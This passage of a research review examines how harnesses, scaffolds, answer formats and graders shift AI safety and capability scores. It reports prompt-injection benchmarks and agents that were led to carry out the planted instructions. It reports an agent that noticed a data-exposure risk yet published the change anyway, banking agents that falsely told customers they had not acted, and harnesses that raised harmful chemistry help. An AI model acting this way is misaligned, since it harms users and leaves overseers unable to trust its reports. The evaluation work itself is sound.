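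Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the drop in accuracy under map-reduce. When models reasoned at length in a single call that kept the answer options, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 30 points.

A small test on commercial software also suggests that the loss isn't inherent in delegation. LangChain's map-reduce chain passes the original question to the workers. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it scored 4 points lower than asking the model directly, a difference of two questions. Gringras's version lost 28 points on the same questions. Two products described as using map-reduce could therefore have very different safety scores, depending on what their code passes to the workers.

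### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question

Gringras tested the answer format separately because of the missing options. Five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They answered each version both directly and through a scaffold that shows three workers the whole question and then merges their answers. This produced 4,400 records.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
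|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format even changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led on multiple choice, with 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus 4.6 led on open-ended questions, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Within each format, the scaffold made almost no difference to the number of safe or correct answers, which stayed at 772 out of 1,100 on multiple choice and went from 843 to 837 on open-ended questions.

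The two formats also used different scoring methods, which seriously confounds these gaps. A program compared multiple-choice letters with an answer key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended replies using a separate rubric for each benchmark. A lenient judge could produce higher open-ended scores even if the models behaved the same in both formats.

In the February post, Gringras argued that the two controls make this unlikely, since a generally lenient judge should have raised their scores too. The October version is rightly more cautious, because a judge could be lenient under the sycophancy rubric and strict under the MMLU rubric. The AI-facts control also has only ten questions, so its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. On MMLU, three questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version had removed, and excluding those questions shrinks the gap in direct answers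 from 8.8 points to 6.0. Gringras suggests blinded human rescoring as a stronger check. Until someone does that, the 19.6 points measure the combined effect of changing the format and the scorer.

Another part of the study shows how much the scorer alone can change results. Gringras rescored the replies to the refusal prompts with a keyword classifier, a common method that looks for typical refusal phrases. Its agreement with the judge was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relying on it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one test, it flagged 39.3% of the worker calls for leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. On a measure of how DeepSeek handles borderline requests, the classifier's scores fell by 14.2 points, while the judge's rose by 3.6. The classifier tended to misclassify long, explanatory refusals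 as partial compliance. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduces wrongful refusals, held up under both scorers.

The judge has better support than the classifier, but that support comes from other models, not people. Opus 4.6 agreed with the judge on 94.7% of a large sample of these replies. In a sample of 50, GPT-5.2's agreement with the judge was only 0.49 on the same scale.

Later work has found that a format change can shift a sycophancy score even when the scorer stays the same, and that the effect differs between models. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied a benchmark that measures how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They moved the instruction on how to format the reply from the user's objection into the original question. On the same 36 multiple-choice questions, scored by a program using exact match in both conditions,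 the move made one small Qwen model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly. In an open-ended test with identical wording, the move lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B by 5.1 points, and an equivalence test supported no effect on the second Qwen model. These experiments don't compare multiple-choice with open-ended questions, so they can't confirm the size of Gringras's gap.

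Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) come closer to repeating the BBQ comparison in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 360 gender questions from BBQ to three small models as multiple-choice questions, rating scales and open-ended questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three on multiple choice and the least biased on open-ended questions. Much of the change came from models declining to commit to an answer when they could write freely. But the comparison has a similar confound, because another model sorted the open-ended replies into BBQ's categories and put refusals and off-topic replies under "unknown", which counts as unbiased. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that this may have reduced the measured bias more than the actual bias.

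Even if the format effect is real, it doesn't fully explain the map-reduce result. Open-ended versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA scored higher than the multiple-choice ones, but map-reduce scored lower even though its workers got open-ended sub-questions. This may be because the splitting call drops context, or because the reducer has to turn loosely related answers into one letter. The study doesn't isolate either step. Gringras wrote in February that the scaffold finding was really a format finding, but now says only that losing the answer options plausibly explains part of the drop in scores.

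### How much one overall safety score can tell

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in all the safe and unsafe answers each factor accounts for. The benchmark accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small partly because of how the calculation works, so it doesn't by itself show that scaffolds hardly matter.

The share is the variance between the four setups' averages divided by the total variance. The averages are 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and their variance is about 0.00086. With 73.7% of all answers safe, the total variance of a safe-or-unsafe outcome is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The ratio is 0.44%, close to the published figure, which comes from a fuller model. A scaffold can therefore add one unsafe answer in every 14 and still produce a very small share.

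The benchmark's share is large mostly because pass rates vary so much across the four benchmarks, from 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ. The calculation also averages over opposite effects, such as those on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart.

Few other datasets allow even this comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance in agent leaderboards to task difficulty and 26% to the benchmark. It can't estimate the scaffold's share well, because most scaffolds on those leaderboards appear in only one benchmark. Gringras avoided that problem by planning to run every model on every benchmark in every setup.

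A related calculation asks whether a model's average over the four benchmarks and four setups would still separate it from other models if someone swapped in different benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, runs from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect reliability):

*G* = *M* / (*M* + *S*/4 + *B*/4 + *E*/16)

Here *M* is the variance between the models' underlying averages. *S* and *B* are the variances from differences in how models react to scaffolds and to benchmarks, and *E* is the remaining variance. The estimate of *M* is about 0.0007, so the models' underlying averages typically differ from their mean by less than 3 points. *B* is much larger, because the models rank differently on different benchmarks.

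The result is *G* = 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models. Within it, an overall score could be anything from worthless to quite reliable, so the result doesn't prove that such scores fail. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a deployment decision on one combined number from this set of tests. Gringras also projects that even 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise *G* only to about 0.51.

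### Limits and replications

The setups in this experiment are much simpler than the agents that companies sell. They have no web search, long-term memory or access to outside systems. The ReAct loop also seldom repeated, so its near-zero average is little evidence about an agent that spends hours working with real tools. The study didn't test dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or whether models deceive their users or developers. Gringras suspects that tests for these are sensitive to format too, but has no data to show it. Many of these tests already use open-ended scenarios, so they may not show the same gap between formats.

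The experiment also cannot show that a scaffold changes a model's underlying values. The models' weights are the same in every setup, and only the information and instructions that each call receives change. A lower score can reflect missing answer options, an unreadable answer or a real increase in biased choices, and all three occurred. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, and excluding them reduces its loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. DeepSeek's biased choices on ambiguous BBQ passages rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. Those biased answers are a problem for the system's users whatever their cause.

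Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Small choices about prompts or parsing could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. Without Opus in the analysis, the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic can no longer be distinguished from zero. Gringras registered the main experiment in advance, published the code, and asked other researchers to repeat the experiment with software built using a different model.

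As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey from June, still called format sensitivity in safety tests "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect", based on evidence from capability benchmarks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Gringras and compares scaffolds under controlled conditions, but it measures how well agents complete tasks, not how safely they behave. A direct replication would be fairly cheap by the field's standards, since the questions and code are public. It could also test the post's prediction that map-reduce, with the published prompts, should lower safety scores on multiple-choice benchmarks by about 7 points on any leading model. The study's own results already count against a drop that large on every model, because Llama 4 and Gemini lost less than 2 points on those benchmarks.

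## Controlled experiments on agents: does one model behave as safely in every harness?

Most of Gringras's tests were single questions. An agent also edits files, runs commands and sends messages, and the harness determines what it can do as well as what it reads. During 2026 several teams ran the same models in different harnesses and counted unsafe outcomes. Their main findings seem to contradict each other. In one study, a model's unsafe rate was more than four times as high in one harness as in another. Another team concluded from 53,100 runs that the harness makes little difference to safety.

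### Large differences for the same model

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 128 cases in which an agent does an ordinary job, such as setting up a search index, and comes across a hostile instruction in a file or message. The outcome is unsafe if the instructed action actually happens. Four models ran in three harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, with three runs per case, and two more models ran in OpenClaw only. GPT-5.4 judged the records and agreed with programmed checks on 89.7% of a sample of 360.

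GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had an unsafe rate of 54.7% in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot is too large to be chance, because the standard deviation across the three runs was 3.2 points in OpenClaw and 1.6 in Nanobot. The model completed nearly as many jobs in Nanobot (92.9%) as in OpenClaw (95.3%), so failure to do the work doesn't explain its lower unsafe rate there. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses.

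The harness's design may not be the only cause. Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and left the other settings at the providers' defaults, so GLM-5.2 may have reasoned less in OpenClaw. They also excluded runs with empty replies or provider errors, which are unlikely to be a random sample. They describe their results as comparisons between complete configurations.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) controls more thoroughly for agents that cause no harm because they are incompetent. Each of its 212 risky coding tasks has a harmless twin with a similar workflow. A risky task enters the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four runs. The task then counts as unsafe if the agent causes harm in any of four risky runs. Programs check for the harm, for example by searching a server's records for a planted secret. The team tested 51 combinations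 of 11 models and five harnesses, for a total of 86,496 runs.

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It passed 96.2% of the matched harmless versions in both harnesses, so competence doesn't explain the gap. Feng, Xiong and colleagues suspect the cause is Codex's instructions, which direct the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. Mini-SWE-agent has no such text. In one Codex run, a different model, Kimi-K3, identified that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited its instructions to work autonomously and published the change. In another Codex run, Kimi-K3 stopped.

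This is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has tested it by removing the instruction. Kimi-K3's overall rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, so whatever affected GLM-5.3 didn't affect every model as much. The sampling settings also differed, since Mini-SWE-agent ran GLM-5.3 at temperature zero while Codex left the temperature to the provider.

The team also concludes that harness choice matters more for stronger models, a group that includes all but two Qwen3.5 models. With stronger models, the same task more often led to harm in one harness but not in another. The overall harm rates don't show this pattern. Across the three harnesses that ran all 11 models, the rates varied by 8.3 and 11.4 percentage points for the two weaker models and by a median of 5.0 for the nine stronger ones. The task-level finding may partly reflect a ceiling, because the weakest model caused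 harm on 89% to 98% of tasks in every harness, which left few tasks that could be harmful in one harness and safe in another.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 openly harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both without a harness, as the baseline, and through five science agents. Three judges running on GPT-5.5 decided whether the answers gave harmful help. Each request got three tries and counted as harmful if any try produced such help.

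GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests when run on its own and on 72% when run inside DrugAgent, a harness for drug discovery. In the same harness, the rate rose by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, and did not change for GPT-6-Luna. Inside STELLA, a biomedical agent, no model's rate rose, and two models' rates each fell by 2 points, which is one request out of 50.

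The scoring rule accounts for part of the 70 points. If each try counts separately, GPT-5.2's rate still rises 48.7 points, from 1.3% to 50.0%. Better scientific ability is an unlikely cause, because DrugAgent lowered the model's accuracy on 50 hard science questions from 62% to 28%. But the model refused far less often, 18.7% of the time inside DrugAgent compared with 98.7% alone. Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful help, however. GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7% in DrugAgent, and its harmful answers stayed below 3%.

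All three teams tested complete products or research systems that differ in many ways at once. Huyut (2026, *The Harness Is the Model*) instead built five related harnesses for a simulated bank and tested four open-weight models (models with downloadable weights) in a preregistered experiment. The basic harness runs the model in a tool loop with the bank's manual in the prompt. Three variants each make one change to it. In the first, the model can reach the manual only by searching it. In the second, the prompt includes a long customer history. In the third, a second call to the same model approves or blocks each action and message. The fifth harness is a pipeline that looks up the relevant records in advance and asks the model for a list of actions.

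Each pairing handled 156 customer cases, for 3,120 in total. A program checked the log of executed actions and counted a case as correct only if the agent took every required action and no forbidden ones. Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged from 87.3% with the searchable manual to 92.1% with the reviewer, a spread of 4.8 points. The spread was 11.5 points for qwen3.8-flash-next, which ranked last among the models with the searchable manual and first with the reviewer, but only 1.9 points for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

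The change in ranking is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. Another model, gemma-4-31b, came first or tied for first in four of the five harnesses. Huyut also tested directly whether the harness effect differs between models and got a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. There is stronger evidence that the reviewer helps. It reduced rule violations from 9.6% of cases in the basic loop to 6.4%, without increasing wrongful refusals.

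### Small differences in everyday work

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, found very little difference in safety between harnesses. It gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records or replying to a clinic without revealing private calendar entries. It tested 12 models in five harnesses, with one pairing missing, and ran each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Of the 53,100 runs, 15.7% were unsafe, meaning they failed at least one of the task's safety criteria.

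For the 11 models that ran in every harness, the average unsafe rate ranged from 14.5% in Codex to 17.5% in Claude Code. Model choice accounted for 75.5% of the variation in unsafe rates across model-harness pairings, and harness choice accounted for 4.7%.

Even the 3-point gap between Codex and Claude Code comes mostly from unfinished runs. Koc and colleagues found that some runs left no files, which fails them on every criterion for the task, including the safety ones. Without these runs, the five harness averages lie between 14.3% and 14.7%.

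The same problem produced the study's most extreme pairing of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had an unsafe rate of 26.0% in Claude Code and between 10.3% and 13.4% in the other harnesses. But 18.9% of its Claude Code runs left no files. If each of those counts as one safety failure, about 9% of the remaining runs were unsafe, which is no worse than in the other harnesses. Missing work makes the model look dangerous here, whereas a grader that defaults to "safe" would have the opposite effect.

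Two other studies had similar results. According to Huyut, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents and found nearly identical rates of harmful violations under three agent frameworks. *ActBench* (2026) ran one DeepSeek model in six harnesses, and the model failed on at least 73.7% of malicious runs in each. The failure rates therefore differed by at most about 26 points between harnesses, and they varied more when the researchers changed the model than when they changed the harness.

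### Average effects and effects in particular pairings

A harness can have no effect on average and still change one model's behaviour drastically. In this invented example, four models run in two harnesses.

| Model | Unsafe in harness X | Unsafe in harness Y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| B | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| C | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| D | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

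Model A is four times as likely to cause harm in harness Y as in harness X, and A and B swap places as the safest model. Someone who compared only the bottom row would miss both changes and conclude that the harness doesn't matter. In Gringras's sycophancy results, Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 similarly moved in opposite directions under the same scaffold.

The shares that Koc and colleagues report come from splitting each pairing's unsafe rate into four parts. For model *m* in harness *h*, the rate is

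*y*ₘₕ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ

where μ is the average over all pairings, αₘ is the distance of the model's own average from μ, and βₕ is the same distance for the harness. The last term, γₘₕ, is whatever remains for that particular pairing, including chance. Squaring each of the last three terms and adding them up over all pairings gives three amounts of variation, which together make up the total. In the example, the models account for 88%, the harnesses for 0% and the remainder for 12%. Model A's fourfold increase is entirely in the remainder.

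The 4.7% in ShellBench is likewise only the β part, the average effect of the harness. The remainder is 19.8%, about four times as large. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the "harness share" as both parts together, which would be 24.5% for the same data. Neither definition is wrong. The average effect is useful to a company that wants one harness for many models, but a developer about to release a known model in a known harness needs the rate for that pairing rather than an average.

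The next table applies this calculation to the published rates from all five main studies. It includes only models that ran in every harness and counts each of the science agents' tries separately. Koc and colleagues published their own shares for the model and the harness.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Xiong and colleagues, coding | 7 × 5 | 92% | 1% | 6% |
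| Koc and colleagues, everyday tasks | 11 × 5 | 76% | 5% | 20% |
| Bai and colleagues, hostile instructions | 4 × 3 | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Huyut, banking | 4 × 5 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Lee and colleagues, science agents | 4 × 5 | 19% | 45% | 36% |

The first row removes much of the apparent conflict. The coding study has one of the largest harness effects on a single model, yet by this measure its harnesses matter even less than those in ShellBench. GLM-5.3's jump from 28.4% to 77.0% is one pairing among 35, and the models' averages range so widely, from 25% to 94%, that differences between models make up most of the total variation. GLM-5.3 alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation within models.

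The shares also depend heavily on which models a team includes. Including both very weak and very strong models increases the model's share, regardless of the harnesses' effects. Koc and colleagues report pass rates, which measure whether work is both correct and safe. The harness accounts for 0.36% of the variation in these rates across all 11 models, but 16.5% across the five highest-scoring models. A company choosing between leading models is closer to the second situation.

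The banking row has the opposite problem, too little variation to divide up, because its four models perform almost equally well. The 20 rates typically differ from their average by 2.9 points, and with 156 cases per pairing, chance alone would produce differences of about 2.4 points, so much of the 42% could be noise. The science row is more reliable, but DrugAgent produces most of its harness effect, and a study without that agent would have found a much smaller effect.

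In the study by Bai and colleagues, the three harnesses have average unsafe rates of 33%, 42% and 55%. That is a spread of 22 points, compared with 3 in ShellBench, so the average effect also differs between the two studies.

### What each study counts as unsafe

OpenClaw and Hermes appear in both of those studies, in versions several months apart. Their average unsafe rates are almost the same in ShellBench, at 15.0% and 14.9%, but are 55% and 42% in the tests with hostile instructions. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran in both studies and did worse in Hermes than in OpenClaw each time, by 2.0 points on everyday tasks and 11.4 points on hostile ones. Codex has the lowest average unsafe rate of the five harnesses in ShellBench, but the highest of five in the coding study.

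A likely reason is that the studies measure different kinds of outcome. ShellBench mostly measures carelessness in ordinary work. In the part of the test intended for public release, the criterion agents failed most often requires a plan for a child's school pickup, and an answer fails if it doesn't mention the pickup. Koc and colleagues found that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that part can be failed by omission in this way, so the measure partly captures whether an answer is complete. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the agent has to decide whether text it finds during its work has any authority. The harness controls how that text reaches the model and what the model learns about its source. After comparing individual runs, Bai and colleagues suggest that these factors cause the differences, though they haven't isolated their effect. *ActBench* is a reason for caution,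 since all six of its harnesses did badly on malicious tasks.

The other two studies each measure something different. Lee and colleagues count harmful answers, whether or not the agent used its tools. Huyut counts violations of a bank's manual, which has some rules stricter than the law, and also counts wrongful refusals as failures.

What the grader reads also affects the comparison between harnesses. In an exploratory analysis of the 287 banking cases with a violation, Huyut found that in 26% the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. In the pipeline harness the figure was 41%. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded these cases as correct refusals, and would have overstated the pipeline's safety most. Because an agent can break rules during a run and still produce a harmless final answer, the auditing framework of Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026)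 counts forbidden tool use, file access and disclosures throughout the run.

A single failure rate can hide a change in behaviour even when the log is complete. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a GLM model in Z.ai's own harness and in Inspect. On one set of cases, the model acted too early in 66% of cases in Z.ai's harness and 29% in Inspect. It never acted in 1% of cases in Z.ai's harness and 37% in Inspect, so the overall failure rate barely changed. For a bank transfer or a medical order, acting too early can have very different consequences from not acting at all.

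### How different the harnesses were and how often each pairing ran

None of these studies samples harnesses at random, so their results don't show how much harnesses matter in general. ShellBench compares five general-purpose agents as shipped, and they may resemble one another on everyday work. The science agents are specialised research systems with little in common. Huyut's harnesses share a role prompt and tools, which may explain the small average spread.

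The studies left out some pairings of model and harness because the harness would have changed the model too much. Feng, Xiong and colleagues didn't test GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, since each harness drops part of the reasoning record that the other company's models need to continue a line of thought. Koc and colleagues left one DeepSeek model out of Hermes because the harness's standard configuration couldn't guarantee which provider served the model. These decisions were sensible, but they exclude pairings that users may run, possibly including some of the least safe.

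The studies also differ in whether and how they repeat runs. ShellBench and the study by Bai and colleagues average over repeats, so their rates describe a typical run. Feng, Xiong and colleagues count a task as unsafe if any of four runs causes harm, which raises the overall rate from 46.0% to 55.0% and means their rates can't be compared directly with those averages. Huyut ran each case once per pairing, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and varied the wording of the customer's message instead of repeating runs.

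Repeated runs matter most for claims that a harness helps some models and not others, because they show how much a score varies when nothing has changed. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), several earlier studies that swapped whole harnesses ran each pairing only once or twice. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), Khan, K. S. and colleagues added the same safety harness to six models and ran each condition once. The unsafe rate fell significantly for two models, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, but not for the other four. These results don't establish that the harness works on only some of the models, because the same underlying effect can produce a significant result for one model and a non-significant result for another. Showing a real difference requires a direct test, like the one that gave Huyut a p-value of 0.07.

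## Controlled experiments on capability: changing the harness, the budget and the machine

A test for dangerous capabilities can make a model look safer than it is if the test stops too early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer whose danger threshold lay between those two success rates would clear the model at the smaller budget but restrict it at the larger one. An ill-suited harness or a machine with too little memory can also hide capability.

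Apart from UK AISI's work on cyberattacks, most controlled experiments on these effects use coding or office tasks, so we can't infer from them how much a better harness would raise scores on a test of dangerous skills. They do show how large such effects can be, and how easily chance can produce a difference that looks like an effect.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Suppose an agent passes 50% of its tasks in one harness and 56% in another. The second harness may be better, or the agent might also have scored 56% on a second run in the first harness. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* separates these possibilities by rerunning models with nothing changed and comparing the effect of a rerun with that of a new harness.

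One experiment ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two are full products with file-editing tools, long system prompts and automatic context compaction. The third gives the model a command line and little else. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, where tests check the agent's fix. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. Four models also attempted a larger set, with 445 tasks that could be scored. The agents worked offline because many had fetched published fixes in early runs with web access.

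Liu and Han call a task a flip if it passes in one of two runs and fails in the other. On the hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for reruns, 13% for harness changes and 26% for model changes. On the larger set, one DeepSeek model had flip rates of 6–8% for reruns and 7–8% for harness changes. Overall scores change less because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The agents' behaviour showed a similar pattern. Liu and Han compared the sets of source files that agents had edited by the end of a task, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical. Two runs in the same harness scored 0.80, two runs in different harnesses 0.79, and two runs with different models 0.74.

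No harness led consistently across the seven models. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2, which rules out an average difference of more than 2 points. A small average difference can still hide a large effect on one model, as in ShellBench's safety results. The estimates for single models are less precise. Of the 12 intervals for the difference between two harnesses, eight stayed within 5 points and four extended further. Liu and Han tightened their equivalence margin from 10 points to 5, which made the test stricter, but they chose the new margin after running the larger set and seeing the data.

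### How many tasks a comparison needs

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the flips carry information about which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each flip is as likely to favour one as the other. The probability that all *d* flips favour the same harness is then

2 × (1/2)*ᵈ*

The smallest possible p-value is 6.3% with five flips and 3.1% with six, so a comparison with fewer than six flips cannot meet the usual 5% threshold. A set of 45 tasks produces only about six flips. Liu and Han calculate that such a test detects a difference of 13 points about half the time, and that it never has the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference, however large.

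A rough formula gives the number of tasks needed for that 80% chance. If a share *f* of tasks flips between runs and the true difference is *δ*, then

*n* ≈ 7.84 *f* / *δ*²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% threshold and the 80% chance. With a flip rate of 14%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 110 tasks, a 5-point difference about 440, and a 2-point difference about 2,700. The formula is slightly optimistic. Liu and Han's exact calculation for 447 tasks gives a detectable difference of 5.2 points.

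Repeating runs also helps distinguish real gains from random variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. In their power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain took about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain took 36.

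Variation between identical runs is a worse problem for a team that cares about one particular task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing was larger than the whole spread between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons using three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time, and reliable comparisons would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs per pairing.

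A gap between harnesses can be significant in one run but not over two. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger coding set, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a gap that was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

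### OpenCode's deficit and its lead

The clearest exception in Liu and Han's results is Qwen3.8-27B. On the larger set, it passed 70.1% of tasks in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The deficit of 8 to 9 points in OpenCode is large enough to detect reliably with 445 tasks.

Part of OpenCode's deficit appears to come from how it handles long replies. It limits each model reply to 32,000 tokens and doesn't ask the model to continue when the limit cuts it off. The limit cut off the last reply in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent hadn't changed any code. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 runs, but it nearly always told the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. No mini-SWE-agent run reached its limit. When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either harness reached a limit or lost its run, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9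 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent.

Two follow-up tests also found improvements, but the results were inconclusive. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's instruction to continue, on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, raised the pass rate from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). The second test had little chance of detecting an effect, because the instruction triggered in only 15% of the repeats, even though the limit had cut off 33 of the 41 original runs. Liu and Han had chosen these tasks for their poor first results, and many went better when rerun without the instruction.

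The deficit is probably real, and the output limit probably explains much of it. But Qwen3.8-27B ran only once in each harness on this task set, so a full rerun would make both claims firmer. A shorter time limit doesn't explain the deficit, because no OpenCode run on the larger set timed out.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode outperformed the other harnesses on the hardest tasks, passing 27 of 45 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23, but it is the largest of 21 comparisons on those tasks, so chance may have inflated it. An evaluator who chose a harness based on the Qwen results would have picked a worse one for DeepSeek.

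### Larger gaps in other experiments

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) found much larger differences with three lightweight models that can each run on a single high-end graphics processor. They tested each model in six harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover, a gap of 44 percentage points. The other two models had gaps of 28 and 37 points between their best and worst harnesses.

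Part of this comes from comparing very different designs. AutoCodeRover and another harness, Agentless, take the model through set stages, and Zhao and colleagues ran both without some of their usual testing. But Qwen3-Coder-Next also solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, which, like OpenHands, lets the model choose its own actions. In 95% of its failures there, the model got stuck in a loop or exhausted its budget. The harnesses had different execution limits, and the team adjusted some of these limits during the study because runs were taking too long. The 41-point gap between OpenHands and SWE-agent is far too large to be chance, but it was measured between these particular configurations and may not reflect the harnesses' designs alone.

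Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 79 of the tasks in at least one of the six harnesses, 16 more than in its best single harness. The gain may come from the variety of harnesses, which would be a reason to try several in a capability test, or just from making six attempts at each task. Zhao and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, because they ran each pairing of model and harness once per task and didn't test six attempts in the same harness.

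Weaker models may depend more on their harness, at least when fixing bugs. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode, the more complex harness, helped weaker models most on bug fixing. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models could make good use of it. Tests of dangerous capabilities increasingly involve long, open-ended tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that the harness will matter less as models improve.

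Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a preregistered study, also counts against that assumption. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a design with planner, actor and rater roles, and a design that writes a plan before carrying it out. Five models attempted each of 139 questions three times. Starace had predicted smaller differences between scaffolds for stronger models, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the two structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did.

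The size of that gain depends on how the analysis treats failed runs. A software fault caused most of the failures among Opus runs in the structured scaffolds, where about a fifth of the attempts at the harder questions didn't finish. On those questions, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points if failed runs count as wrong and 28 if the analysis excludes those with the fault. On the easier questions, the same exclusion shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3. The 28-point gap can't be attributed to the way the scaffolds organise the model's calls, because the ReAct agent had an interactive web browser while the structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor.

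Unequal settings are an even bigger problem in *Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 tasks such as planning a trip or comparing products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of them in Codex, 22.1% in Goose, 20.8% in Pi and 13.0% in Qwen Code, but it ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and at medium in the other three. In Codex, moving another model, GPT-6 Sol, from medium to high effort raised its score by 10.4 points, the same as the gap between Luna's scores in Codex and Goose.

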